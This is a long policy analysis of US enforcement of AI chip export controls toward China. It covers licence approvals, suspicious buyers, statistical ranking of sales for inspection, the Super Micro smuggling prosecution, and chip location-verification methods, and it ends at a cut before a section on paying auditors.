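| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | On the Pentagon's list, according to the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary | Yes |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary | Not named |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed | Yes |
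| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 | Not named |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 | Not named |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed | Yes |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed | Yes |

The Defense Department keeps a list of companies that it says work with the Chinese military. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) identifies four of the approved buyers as being on the list. Those four received approvals for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Some approved buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr. Being on the list does not by itself prohibit a commercial export. A reviewer could reasonably treat it as a serious warning, but a chip that BIS licensed for Tencent has not been diverted if it stays with Tencent.

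Several buyers received exactly 75,000 chips from one supplier, which suggests a ceiling. If so, it apparently applied to each supplier separately, because Tencent and ByteDance each got another 75,000 from AMD through a wholly owned subsidiary. The subsidiaries' names do not make the connection obvious; Tencent's, for example, is called Oriental Power Holdings. To work out how much computing power one group could buy, an official would first have to link the ownership records.

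The committee also said that Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as low in every application. BIS cannot use a rating that never changes to decide which applications to examine. The exporters want the sale, so BIS should not expect them to rate the risk as high, and it would learn more by asking for the facts behind the rating.

New Matrix and Maginfra also appeared in Nvidia's applications. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called both companies fake and described them as suspected smuggling fronts, but he treated approval of sales to them as a hypothetical ("if BIS approved"). Swanson and colleagues report that BIS did approve sales to New Matrix. Their evidence supports criticism of the review, but neither they nor the committee showed that New Matrix sent chips to an unauthorised user.

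BIS told CNBC that Congress had received information about denials as well as approvals, and that several government agencies take part in licensing decisions. Nvidia said the process had taken more than six months and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. AMD said it complies with US export law. Inquisitr quotes Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, who took the refusal of about three-quarters of the requested chips as evidence that BIS was not approving everything.

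BIS's rejection of most of the volume shows that it imposed some limit, but is little evidence of how carefully officials checked the buyers they accepted. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the New York Times she doubted whether either Commerce or Nvidia was doing enough to make sure buyers followed the terms of their licences.

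The tables the committee released date from 11 May 2026 and describe the chips as "Approved, not shipped". Some shipments followed. In November, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales of H200s and related chips in China in one quarter, and said it had since stopped shipping H200s there. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved for the two suppliers. An estimate of China's computing power that counted every approved chip would therefore be far too high.

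Companies that assemble servers need a second comparison, because the export filing may record only the delivery to them. If an assembler receives 8,000 licensed chips, it should be able to show that 1,000 eight-chip servers went to the approved customers. If those customers confirm receiving only 900, 800 chips are missing. For New Matrix, this comparison would reveal much more than another visit to its empty office.

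### Chinese-owned buyers in California

A company that buys chips inside the United States may never appear in a licence application. *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (CBS News, November 2026) reported that Nvidia was selling to at least two Californian companies with Chinese owners. *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) summarises CBS's findings from dozens of company filings and court records.

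One of the two, RiCloud AI, is a data-centre company in San Jose. Its parent is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong, so RiCloud's Chinese ownership was on public record. Nvidia made RiCloud a partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated and counts sales to it as domestic. CBS also pointed out that the parent's chief executive has a degree from a Chinese military university, but this is weak evidence about who uses the chips today.

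RiCloud signed a $120 million agreement to lease 300 B300 servers to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. On its face, Agencia fails the line-of-business check. The price of $400,000 a server does not look strange, though, since it would pay for roughly nine to fifteen months at the rents in Liquid Compute's index over the past year. Companies do change business, and somebody could settle much of the doubt by asking where the servers are, who logs in to them and whether Agencia has customers of its own. The servers would draw more than 4 megawatts before cooling, so if they are running, they must be in a real data centre.

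The other company, Aivres, used to be called Inspur, like its blacklisted Chinese parent. According to Asia Times, the group's listed company called its American unit Aivres in an August 2023 report, five months after the blacklisting, and the unit has since stopped being its subsidiary. A search of current company names for "Inspur" would no longer find it, but a search by registration number or former name should. Aivres itself is not on the blacklist, and Nvidia gives it the highest rank in its partner programme.

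Trade records analysed by the New York Times show that Aivres also exported about $3 billion worth of computers containing Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. According to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026), the recipients in Malaysia included Megaspeed and another cloud provider, Aolani. Whether those exports needed licences depends on who owned the recipients and what Aivres knew about them. Aivres's Chinese connections would be a reason to look more closely, but they do not make a sale to an unrelated Malaysian company illegal.

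If RiCloud buys servers in California and keeps them there, it exports nothing, so its purchase is ordinarily a lawful domestic sale, even though its parent is in Shenzhen. The legal position of the main cases differs accordingly:

| Case | Position on the public evidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | Alleged diversion: prosecutors say the chips went to China illegally | A plea or verdict |
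| New Matrix | A questionable licence | Proof that chips went to an unapproved user, or that the application contained false statements |
| RiCloud AI | A domestic sale, apparently lawful | An export without a required licence, or a seller who knew that one was planned |

US authorities have not accused RiCloud or its parent of any violation, according to Kommersant, and Faisal notes that CBS did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing. But the Janford case also began with chips inside the United States. Nvidia and the server builders could reduce this risk by asking large domestic buyers the same ownership questions as foreign ones and recording where the servers will run. If one of those servers turned up in China, BIS could then start its investigation with a name, an address and serial numbers.

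## Ranking suspicious sales when most are legitimate

A two-month-old company that orders 50 servers may be a smuggler's front or an ambitious cloud business. Most buyers are honest, so even a test that is rarely wrong can flag more honest buyers than smugglers.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose BIS has records of 10,000 sales, and smugglers diverted the chips in 200 of them, a base rate of 2%. A price test that flags 60% of the diverted sales and 5% of the legitimate ones would flag 120 diverted sales and 490 legitimate ones. Inspectors who investigated all 610 flagged sales would find diversion in about 20% of them and miss the other 80 diverted sales.

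These numbers are invented, and the 60% is optimistic because a front company can pay the normal price. If only 20% of diverted sales had unusual prices, the test would produce 40 correct flags and the same 490 false alarms, so fewer than 8% of the flags would be right.

BIS could add a second test, such as whether the buyer has a data centre that could run the servers. Suppose this test flags 50% of diverted sales and 2% of legitimate ones, and its errors are independent of the price test's. Sixty diverted sales and about ten legitimate ones would fail both tests. If BIS investigated only those, 86% of its investigations would find diversion, but it would miss the other 140 diverted sales. If it investigated every sale that failed at least one test, it would catch 160 of the 200 diverted sales. It would also investigate 676 legitimate ones, so only 19% of its investigations would find diversion.

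### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the same answers without counting sales. It is simplest in odds form:

odds of diversion after a flag = odds before the flag × (share of diverted sales flagged ÷ share of legitimate sales flagged)

Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. Before any test, the odds are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. The price test's likelihood ratio is 60% ÷ 5% = 12, so a price flag changes the odds to 12 to 49. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, so 12 ÷ 61, or about 20%. The data-centre test's ratio is 50% ÷ 2% = 25. If both tests flag a sale, multiplying 12 by 25 gives odds of 300 to 49, or a probability of about 86%.

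Passing a test makes a sale less likely to be a diversion. In this example, 40% of diverted sales and 95% of legitimate ones pass the price test, a ratio of 0.42. A normal price therefore lowers the probability of diversion from 2% to 0.9%, which is not much reassurance about a large order.

The results depend heavily on the base rate, which nobody has measured for chip transactions:

| Base rate | Probability of diversion after a price flag | After both flags |
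|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 23% |
| 2% | 20% | 86% |
| 10% | 57% | 97% |

If the base rate of diversion is the same for every sale, an error in it changes the probabilities but not the order of the list, so BIS could still start at the top. The order changes if diversion is more common among some sellers than others. One price flag on a small reseller in a high-risk country might then deserve attention before two flags on a server builder's regular customer.

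### Warning signs that overlap

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if the signs are independent among both diverted and legitimate sales, and many signs of diversion are not. For example, a new company has few earlier purchases, so almost any large order will look unusual compared with its past.

Suppose half of diverted sales and 10% of legitimate ones involve a new company, and the same percentages involve an unusually large order. Each sign has a likelihood ratio of 5, and multiplying them gives 25, which raises the probability of diversion from 2% to 34%. But suppose the records show that 45% of diverted sales and 8% of legitimate ones have both signs. The true ratio for the pair is then 45 ÷ 8, or 5.6, which raises the probability to only 10%. The second sign adds almost nothing because most sales involving a new company also involve a large order, whether or not the chips are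 diverted.

An analyst can avoid this mistake by counting how often signs occur together, or by using logistic regression, which estimates the weight of each sign while taking the others into account. Both approaches need many confirmed cases. With only a few dozen, BIS would do better to group related signs and count each group once. Company age, credit history and order size compared with past orders could form one group, while a payment from an unrelated Chinese company would belong in another.

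### How many sales inspectors can check

There is no natural score above which a sale becomes suspicious. The cut-off depends on how many sales inspectors have time to check. Sorting the 10,000 sales by their results on the two independent tests gives four groups:

| Result | Sales | Diverted | Share diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed both tests | 70 | 60 | 86% |
| Failed only the data-centre test | 226 | 40 | 18% |
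| Failed only the price test | 540 | 60 | 11% |
| Passed both | 9,164 | 40 | 0.4% |

Inspectors would find 60 diverted sales with 70 checks, 100 with 296, and 160 with 836. Finding the last 40 would take another 9,164 checks. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) similarly measures fraud tests by the share of frauds that inspectors catch at a given capacity. It also allows for transactions arriving one after another, so inspectors have to decide whether to check today's sale before they see next month's.

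BIS has little capacity to inspect exports. According to findings in a bill before the U.S. Congress, it had only 11 export control officers abroad as of 2025. The same findings say its officers carried out more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024, inspecting whether exported goods were where, and with whom, the exporter said they would be. Those checks covered every kind of controlled product, and BIS processed more than 45,000 licence applications in 2024. The Commerce Department's inspector general reported in June that officers conduct post-shipment checks on less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year (Commerce OIG, 2026).

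BIS could save inspectors' time by first asking all 836 flagged buyers for a lease, an electricity bill and a list of serial numbers, then visiting only those with poor answers. It would still need to make visits even with better software, and CSIS recommended 48 more enforcement positions alongside the technology budget it proposed.

Choosing the right shipments to check also matters more when few checks are possible. In a May audit of controls on Russia and Belarus, Commerce OIG (2026) found weaknesses in how BIS selects high-risk shipments, documents the results and assigns final ratings. Poor documentation makes later selections worse because BIS cannot learn which warning signs were reliable.

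### Ranking by chips as well as probability

A sale with a high probability of diversion may involve very few chips. BIS could multiply the probability by the number of chips to get the expected number diverted, then compare that with the time an investigation would take:

| | Sale A | Sale B | Sale C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of diversion | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chips | 16 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Expected chips diverted | 9.6 | 120 | 200 |
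| Days to investigate | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Expected chips per day | 4.8 | 24 | 10 |

Ranking by probability puts sale A first, although it involves only two eight-chip servers. Ranking by expected chips puts sale C first. But an inspector could investigate four sales like B in the 20 days C would take, covering 480 expected chips instead of 200. If the sales involve different models, BIS should count H100-equivalents. If a buyer would probably keep some of the chips, BIS should multiply the count by the share likely to be diverted.

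Customs and tax researchers already rank cases in similar ways. *GraphFC* (2023) predicts how likely an importer is to have understated the value of its goods and how much extra revenue an inspection would raise. *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025) estimates the immediate revenue from a Pakistani tax audit, its effect on the taxpayer's later payments and its cost. The effect on later behavior could also be large for chips, because catching a reseller on a small sale may prevent much bigger ones.

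Smugglers can split their orders to exploit a ranking by size. If 250 front companies each buy one eight-chip server, and each sale has a 10% probability of diversion, every sale has an expected loss of only 0.8 chips, so none will reach the top of the list. BIS should therefore add up the orders of companies that share owners, telephone numbers or bank accounts before ranking them.

### Why some checks should be random

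Known diversion cases are a poor guide to undetected ones because most came to light through tips or unrelated investigations. A model trained on them would learn the traits of careless or unlucky smugglers. If analysts also label every uninspected sale as legitimate, the model will learn to classify sales that resemble undetected diversion as legitimate.

Letting the model choose inspections makes this worse. If it gives Indonesian buyers low scores, nobody inspects them, so no Indonesian cases turn up and the scores stay low. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studies this problem for insurance claims. In their simulations, always investigating the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud could stop a model from ever learning the true pattern. Choosing claims at random, with chances proportional to their predicted probabilities,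 corrected this. Under that method, a sale with a 40% score would be 20 times as likely to be inspected as one with a 2% score, but BIS would still inspect some sales with 2% scores.

Buyers also adapt. If BIS announced that it would inspect every company less than a year old, smugglers would buy older companies. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025), a paper on detecting manipulated numbers in customs declarations, notes that fraud persists partly because fraudsters can change their patterns as analysis improves. With random checks, a smuggler who looks ordinary could still be inspected.

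Random checks reduce the number of diverted sales that BIS finds. Suppose BIS has 300 inspections and moves 30 of them from sales that failed only the data-centre test to sales drawn at random from the 10,000. It would give up about five discoveries, while the 30 random sales would contain 0.6 diverted ones on average, and more than half the time they would contain none. Thirty checks a year are therefore too few to measure a 2% base rate quickly, though BIS could combine several years' results.

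Some agencies accept this drawback and select some cases at random. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) cites older figures from Britain, where officials chose 55% of tax audits at their own discretion, 35% were chosen by risk score and 10% at random. A Korean customs presentation to APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, shows random selection alongside fixed rules and AI.

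Targeted checks can't replace random ones for measuring the base rate. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks the foreign recipients of American weapons, and Jensen notes that it selects the transactions most at risk. In fiscal 2022, 67 of 226 completed checks (30%) were unfavourable, according to WTTL's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*. But the reasons included unanswered questions and inconsistent paperwork. Only three checks, about 1% of the total, identified unauthorised re-exports or transfers, and the programme did not class even those as diversion. A model trained to predict "unfavourable" results would mostly identify companies that respond poorly to enquiries.

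### What tax and customs agencies have found

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has something BIS lacks: about 15,000 randomly selected audits a year. It uses them to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to train the model that selects other returns for audit. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing. Each year, every method could pick 600 returns from more than 10,000, and it learned the results a year later. They ran the simulation 20 times:

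| Method | Unreported tax found | Audits finding less than $200 | Average error in estimated underreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7m | 53% | 1.5% |
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6m | 37% | 16.4% |
| Random, weighted by risk | $41.5m | 38% | 0.4% |

Targeted selection found more than three times as much money as random selection. Weighting random selection by risk kept nearly all of that gain, and the $2.1 million difference between the two targeted methods was within the statistical uncertainty.

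The weighted method can still measure the whole population because analysts divide each result by that return's known chance of selection. For chips, suppose inspectors check half of 200 high-risk sales and 1% of the other 9,800. They find 30 diverted sales in the high-risk group and one in the other. The estimated total is 30 ÷ 0.5 + 1 ÷ 0.01, or 160. This estimate is right on average but unstable, since one more discovery among the low-risk sales would raise it to 260. The weighted method was also unstable in the IRS simulation, where its estimates varied about twice as much from run to run as those from purely random audits.

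Customs data show how badly a model can do without random checks. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, used records from three African countries that had inspected nearly all their imports, so they knew which declarations were fraudulent. They simulated a gradual reduction to inspecting 10% of goods, with the model relearning every week from the inspected goods alone. The table shows the extra revenue each method collected near the end, as a share of the most that inspecting 10% of goods could have brought in:

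| Country | Highest-risk goods only | Nine-tenths highest-risk, one-tenth random |
|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% |

Trade patterns had changed in country T. For one type of product, a country that had supplied little in 2015 soon became the main source, and the model kept selecting goods whose inspection added no new information. The chip trade could change as abruptly, for example if smugglers moved from Malaysia to a country the November 2026 rule doesn't cover. But random checks made almost no difference in two of the three countries, so they are better seen as protection against such changes than as a reliable way to catch more fraud.

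Both studies used past records to compare computer methods with one another. Senegal's tax authority tested a risk-scoring formula against its own inspectors in real audits, with each selecting half of the annual programme. The formula gave higher scores to firms whose tax returns disagreed with customs or government payment records, or differed from those of similar firms. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits selected by the formula than those they had selected themselves, and that the formula's audits detected 47% less evasion. A machine-learning model would have done only moderately better than the formula.

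The size of the gap is uncertain. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues put the shortfall at 89% in another version of the paper, but in their 2022 version they found no significant difference in the amounts inspectors demanded. The 47% estimate has the best support because World Bank analysts reproduced the results behind it, according to *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026). The inspectors also carried out the audits, so they may have worked harder on the cases they had chosen.

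In the 2022 version, the formula was better than inspectors at finding evasion among firms with customs or payment data from third parties, but worse among the rest. Only about 28% of taxpayers had such data. BIS is probably more like Senegal's tax authority than the IRS, because it has few independent records of foreign resales and no large set of random checks. Replacing officials who know the trade with a score would be unwise.

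Algorithms may suit narrower tasks better, such as predicting the normal price of a server. *Discretion versus algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment on valuing property for tax in Dakar, Senegal. According to the abstract on TaxProf Blog, algorithms were more accurate than officials, and fully rule-based valuations were better than those that combined the two. Predicting a server's price is more like valuing property than like guessing which company is lying.

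Better information also helps only if the person receiving it wants to act. In Madagascar, giving customs inspectors independent price advice on high-risk imports raised fraud findings by 21.7 percentage points but tax collection by only 5.2, according to *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* In a separate randomised trial there, inspectors who received detailed comments on risks reported more fraud. But the World Bank says tax revenue hardly changed, especially on the declarations with the most money at stake, and points to corruption and poor incentives. A warning about a chip sale could fail in the same way if it went only to a seller whose staff were involved in the diversion.

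### A fair trial on chip exports

BIS could test its methods by dividing inspections among sales that officials choose, sales with the highest scores and sales drawn at random. *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018), the registered plan for the Senegalese trial, is a useful model. Inspectors proposed their cases before seeing the algorithm's, and the shorter audits included a random group. A chip trial should also hide from inspectors which method chose each sale, so that they put the same effort into each.

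For every sale in the pool, including those nobody inspects, BIS should save:

- the price, order, ownership and other data available on the day of selection
- the score and the officials' choice, including cases that both methods picked
- the chance that the sale had of being selected

Without the original data, analysts might later assume the score reflected information that arrived only during the investigation. For each inspection, BIS should record the days and money spent, the serial numbers found and the number of chips missing. It should record proven diversion separately from lawful moves, refused visits and unanswered letters. Checking all three groups again a year later would catch some buyers who moved their servers after the first visit.

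Unfinished inspections can make a ranking method look more accurate than it is, because inspectors may have abandoned its hardest cases. If they plan 200 checks, complete 180 and find 18 diverted sales, the true number among the 200 could be from 18 to 38, depending on the 20 unchecked sales.

Such a trial would take a large share of BIS's capacity. BIS would need about 200 inspections per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one that is right 20% of the time and one that is right 10% of the time. Another 200 random inspections would bring the total to 600, over 40% of the end-use checks BIS carried out for all products in fiscal 2024. Spread over three years, the trial would take 200 inspections a year. At a 2% base rate, the random group might contain only four diverted sales, but BIS could learn from them how smugglers avoid both the officials and the score.

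## From a suspicious record to enforcement

When a sale comes near the top of BIS's list, the agency has a reason to ask questions but not yet a reason to punish anyone. Its options run from a phone call to a criminal referral, and they require different amounts of proof:

| Step | What BIS needs | What the step can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Question the seller | No proof | An explanation, or a false statement that BIS can use later |
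| Demand records | A link between the records and a possible violation | Invoices, emails and serial numbers, mostly from companies within reach of US courts |
| Hold a shipment | Grounds to suspect that the export would be unlawful | Time to check before the goods leave the United States |
| Inspect | Access, usually with the foreign government's consent | Evidence of where the chips are that day |
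| Refuse a licence or attach conditions | A judgement that the risk is too high | No lawful sale, or one with inspections and reports |
| Put a company on the Entity List | Specific facts that point to a significant risk | A licence requirement for the company's future purchases |
| Impose a civil fine | Proof that a violation more likely than not took place | Up to about $375,000 or twice the value of the sale, whichever is larger |
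| Refer the case for prosecution | For a conviction, proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant broke the law wilfully | Up to 20 years in prison |

BIS does not have to take these steps in order. If the seller's staff may be involved, a friendly enquiry gives them time to prepare a story, so it is better to get the freight company's records first. BIS can also issue a temporary denial order, which bars a company from trading in American goods for up to 180 days, if BIS can show that the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation.

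Putting a foreign company on the Entity List can hurt it more than a fine, yet BIS needs less proof to do it. BIS cited only a risk of diversion when it listed Megaspeed, but to fine the company it would have had to show that Megaspeed had violated a particular regulation. The lower standard of proof makes the list useful against companies whose records BIS can't obtain. The list is less useful against a front company, because the owners can register another one.

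Licence conditions could prevent some problems. Avellar and Grunewald note that approved foreign data centres in BIS's Validated End User programme must already keep inventory logs and report twice a year. BIS could ask the same of any large buyer that needs a licence, a group that has included many buyers in Southeast Asia since November 2026.

### Why an odd price proves no offence

Export rules do not set server prices. In the earlier example of sale A, a two-month-old company paid $720,000 each for 16 servers that should have cost about $523,000 each. To fine the exporter for shipping them without a licence, BIS would need evidence other than the price to establish which chips the servers contained, where they went and who owned the buyer, and to show that the sale needed a licence and had none.

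If the exporter itself shipped without a required licence, BIS can impose a civil fine even if the exporter believed that the sale was lawful. If the exporter sold lawfully to a reseller that later sent the servers to China, BIS has to show that the exporter knew of the plan or avoided finding out ("self-blinding"). The price can help BIS show this. For example, if a sales manager wondered in an email why the customer was paying 38% too much, and nobody asked the customer, that would be evidence of self-blinding. Senators noted in a letter about the Super Micro case, published by the Senate Banking Committee, that BIS's guidance treats self-blinding as a reason for a harsher penalty.

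Messages are usually much better evidence than invoices of what people knew and intended. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a case against three men accused of ordering servers for supposed customers in Thailand. One order, from October 2023, was for 750 servers at $170 million, or about $227,000 each. When one of the men drafted a pitch that mentioned Chinese buyers, another allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." A company's compliance checks stopped the 750-server order and a later attempt to buy 500 servers, but prosecutors can charge a conspiracy even if no chip reaches China.

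### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution so far shows how long it can take to get from records to court. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and joined its board in 2023; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the indictment dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023.

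Prosecutors say a front company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers while pretending it would use them itself. Servers worth $510 million, about a fifth of the total, allegedly went to China in April and May 2025 alone. The indictment also describes a hold on shipments to the front company. A hold gives a diverter a strong reason to stage an inspection, because the buyer has to show that it still has the earlier deliveries before it can get more.

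The servers were allegedly already in China when a Commerce Department officer came to see them in December 2025. According to the indictment, the officer saw non-working replicas carrying the servers' labels, and Sun made false statements during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and to a fourth count involving obstruction of justice. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove what Liaw knew. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The court moved his trial from November to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena (Patel 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling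 Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The Megaspeed allegations in the new indictment, which prosecutors unsealed in December, could delay the trial again.

Super Micro is not a defendant. It ended Sun's contract and cut ties with the other two men, and it says the case has not affected its operations. But Gerut reports that the company was conducting an internal investigation and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission sent it a second subpoena in April. Authorities in Taiwan carried out raids in 2026, and in August prosecutors there charged nine people over the 74 B300 servers described earlier.

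| Date | Event | Months since the alleged start |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The scheme begins, according to prosecutors | 0 |
| April–May 2025 | $510 million worth of servers allegedly go to China | 18–19 |
| December 2025 | A Commerce officer inspects the replicas | 26 |
| March 2026 | Prosecutors charge three men | 29 |
| October 2026 | Sun pleads guilty | 36 |
| March 2027 | Liaw's trial is due to begin | 41 |

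By the time of the trial, the earliest servers could be more than three years old. A conviction might deter other sellers, but Chinese users would already have gotten most of the benefit from the chips.

The quantity of servers was a better warning than their price. No public account of the case suggests that an abnormal price exposed the scheme, but a little-known company was buying billions of dollars' worth of servers and allegedly had no room to run them. If the servers left from the United States, as the smuggling charge implies, BIS should also have had export filings showing the front company's name and the value of each shipment. An analyst could have added up those filings and asked for the company's data-centre leases without needing any secret information.

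The shipping records alone would have misled investigators, because the deliveries to Southeast Asia were real. The serial numbers became evidence only when investigators could compare the labels with working machines. According to Patel, surveillance footage also helped, allegedly showing Sun and another man preparing the replicas.

### Four ways to check where chips are now

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that a company submit its inventory, rack layout and the names of its representatives before an inspection. The inspector should then check the representatives' credentials, look for tampered labels and make sure that the machines work. Confirming that a server runs takes longer than reading its label, but it would have exposed a non-working replica during the December 2025 visit.

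The two researchers compare visits with several remote checks:

| Method | Cost and intrusion | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | High: travel, staff time and access to the building | High | Covers one site on one day, and a buyer can stage it |
| Remote video | Lower, after somebody has installed or arranged the cameras | Medium | A buyer can stage the scene or fake the video with AI |
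| Random return request | Low for BIS, but the buyer loses the use of a chip | High | Untried in export control |
| Signal delay | Low for each check | High | Works only on chips that are switched on and connected |

Site visits are hard to expand. If each one takes two inspectors five working days, including travel and paperwork, visiting 1,000 sites a year would take 10,000 working days, or about 45 full-time inspectors, roughly four times the 11 officers BIS had abroad in 2025. Visits therefore make most sense for the largest buyers and for those that fail a check that takes less staff time.

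A video inspection can use a fixed camera or a live walkthrough in which an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go. The walkthrough is harder to fake because the auditor can suddenly ask to see the back of a particular rack or have somebody disconnect a cable. But a replica that fooled an officer standing next to it would probably also fool one watching on a screen.

In a random return request, BIS or an auditor picks a serial number and gives the owner a short deadline to send in that chip for examination. Suppose a company has diverted 300 of its 1,000 chips. If BIS asks for five at random, the chance that the company still has all five is about 17% (0.7^5), so it has about an 83% chance of being caught. The deadline has to be too short for the company to get a diverted chip back from China. An honest company may object to taking apart a working server, and a missed deadline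 could be due to a customs delay.

### How signal delay reveals a location

For a delay check, a trusted "landmark" server sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the time shows how far away it could be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows about 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip in Malaysia answers a landmark in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away by fibre. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds by fibre, and about 25 even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

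The owner can delay an answer but can't send it faster than light, so cheating makes a chip look farther away, not nearer, unless the owner extracts the secret key and installs it in another machine close to the landmark. Slow answers are weaker evidence than fast ones, because a congested network can delay a reply even when the owner isn't cheating. BIS would need several landmarks and repeated measurements before it accused anyone.

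The Super Micro defendants could have made an excuse for failing this check, because the servers the officer came to inspect were supposedly in storage. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method provides little information about chips that are being shipped or stored. BIS could require the owner to connect a random sample of stored chips within a few days. If the chips did not connect, BIS would then visit, which is how the researchers suggest combining the methods.

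A location check also does not identify the user. A server owned by a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary would pass the check if it were in Malaysia, even if the sale had needed a licence. Investigators would still need the ownership records.

Nvidia has developed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, and Huang told the Senate that it was already in use. A company-run system could start sooner than a government one, but BIS would need direct access to the results. Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips is disputed, which is a good reason not to rely on a seller's summary.

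### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department six months from enactment to require a location-verification mechanism on controlled AI chips before export. Companies with export licences would also have to tell BIS if they had credible information that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or user.

Congress does not appear to have enacted the bill. In May 2026, Gerut listed it among eight AI and export-control bills still before Congress, separately from 21 bills that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had considered in one April session. If the bill doesn't pass before a new Congress takes office in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

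Nvidia has argued against building "kill switches" and back doors into chips, which foreign customers might fear and hackers might exploit. A delay check needs neither, because the chip only has to answer a message. The security of the key and software is still a reasonable concern. The reporting duty would be useful even without the technology, because a company that learned of a diversion would have to tell BIS instead of waiting for a subpoena.

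### Money, staff and computers

All of this depends on an agency whose budget was about $191 million in fiscal 2025. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. According to Gerut, the request covers 1,077 positions and would double the workforce devoted to export controls. Congress had already approved an extra $44 million, partly for enforcement and modernisation, and provided for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland.

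The request includes nearly $152 million for 290 enforcement agents and 23 support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That is about 80% of the whole agency's 2025 budget, or about $486,000 per position, which presumably includes much more than salaries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the committee that the agents would bring in far more in fines than they cost.

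Recent penalties give that argument some support. In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China. The largest penalty, $252 million against Applied Materials, was twice the $126 million value of the chip-making equipment it had shipped. In the other large case, the software company Cadence agreed to pay $95 million and admitted that employees had transferred chip-design technology to a Chinese university.

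However, neither case involved smuggled AI chips. Applied Materials and Cadence are large American companies that can pay and want to keep exporting, whereas a front company may have no assets by the time BIS finds it. If BIS judged its agents by revenue, they would have a reason to pursue established companies' violations and neglect small resellers. The number of chips recovered or kept out of China would be a better measure, though harder to calculate.

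New money will also take time to have an effect. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* describes licensing bottlenecks and staff departures at BIS while its workload was growing. Agents need training, and the lawyer David Rybicki told Gerut that most export investigations take years to develop. Many cases that new agents open in 2027 may not reach court before 2029 or 2030.

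Better computers could help sooner. Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform where exporters would upload licences, invoices, waybills and warehouse receipts for automatic comparison. If a licence covered 80 servers but the warehouse received only 60, the platform could flag the discrepancy for a person to review. They do not expect even $450 million to give BIS enough resources for its work, so they would have private companies do much of the checking.

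### Paying auditors and informants

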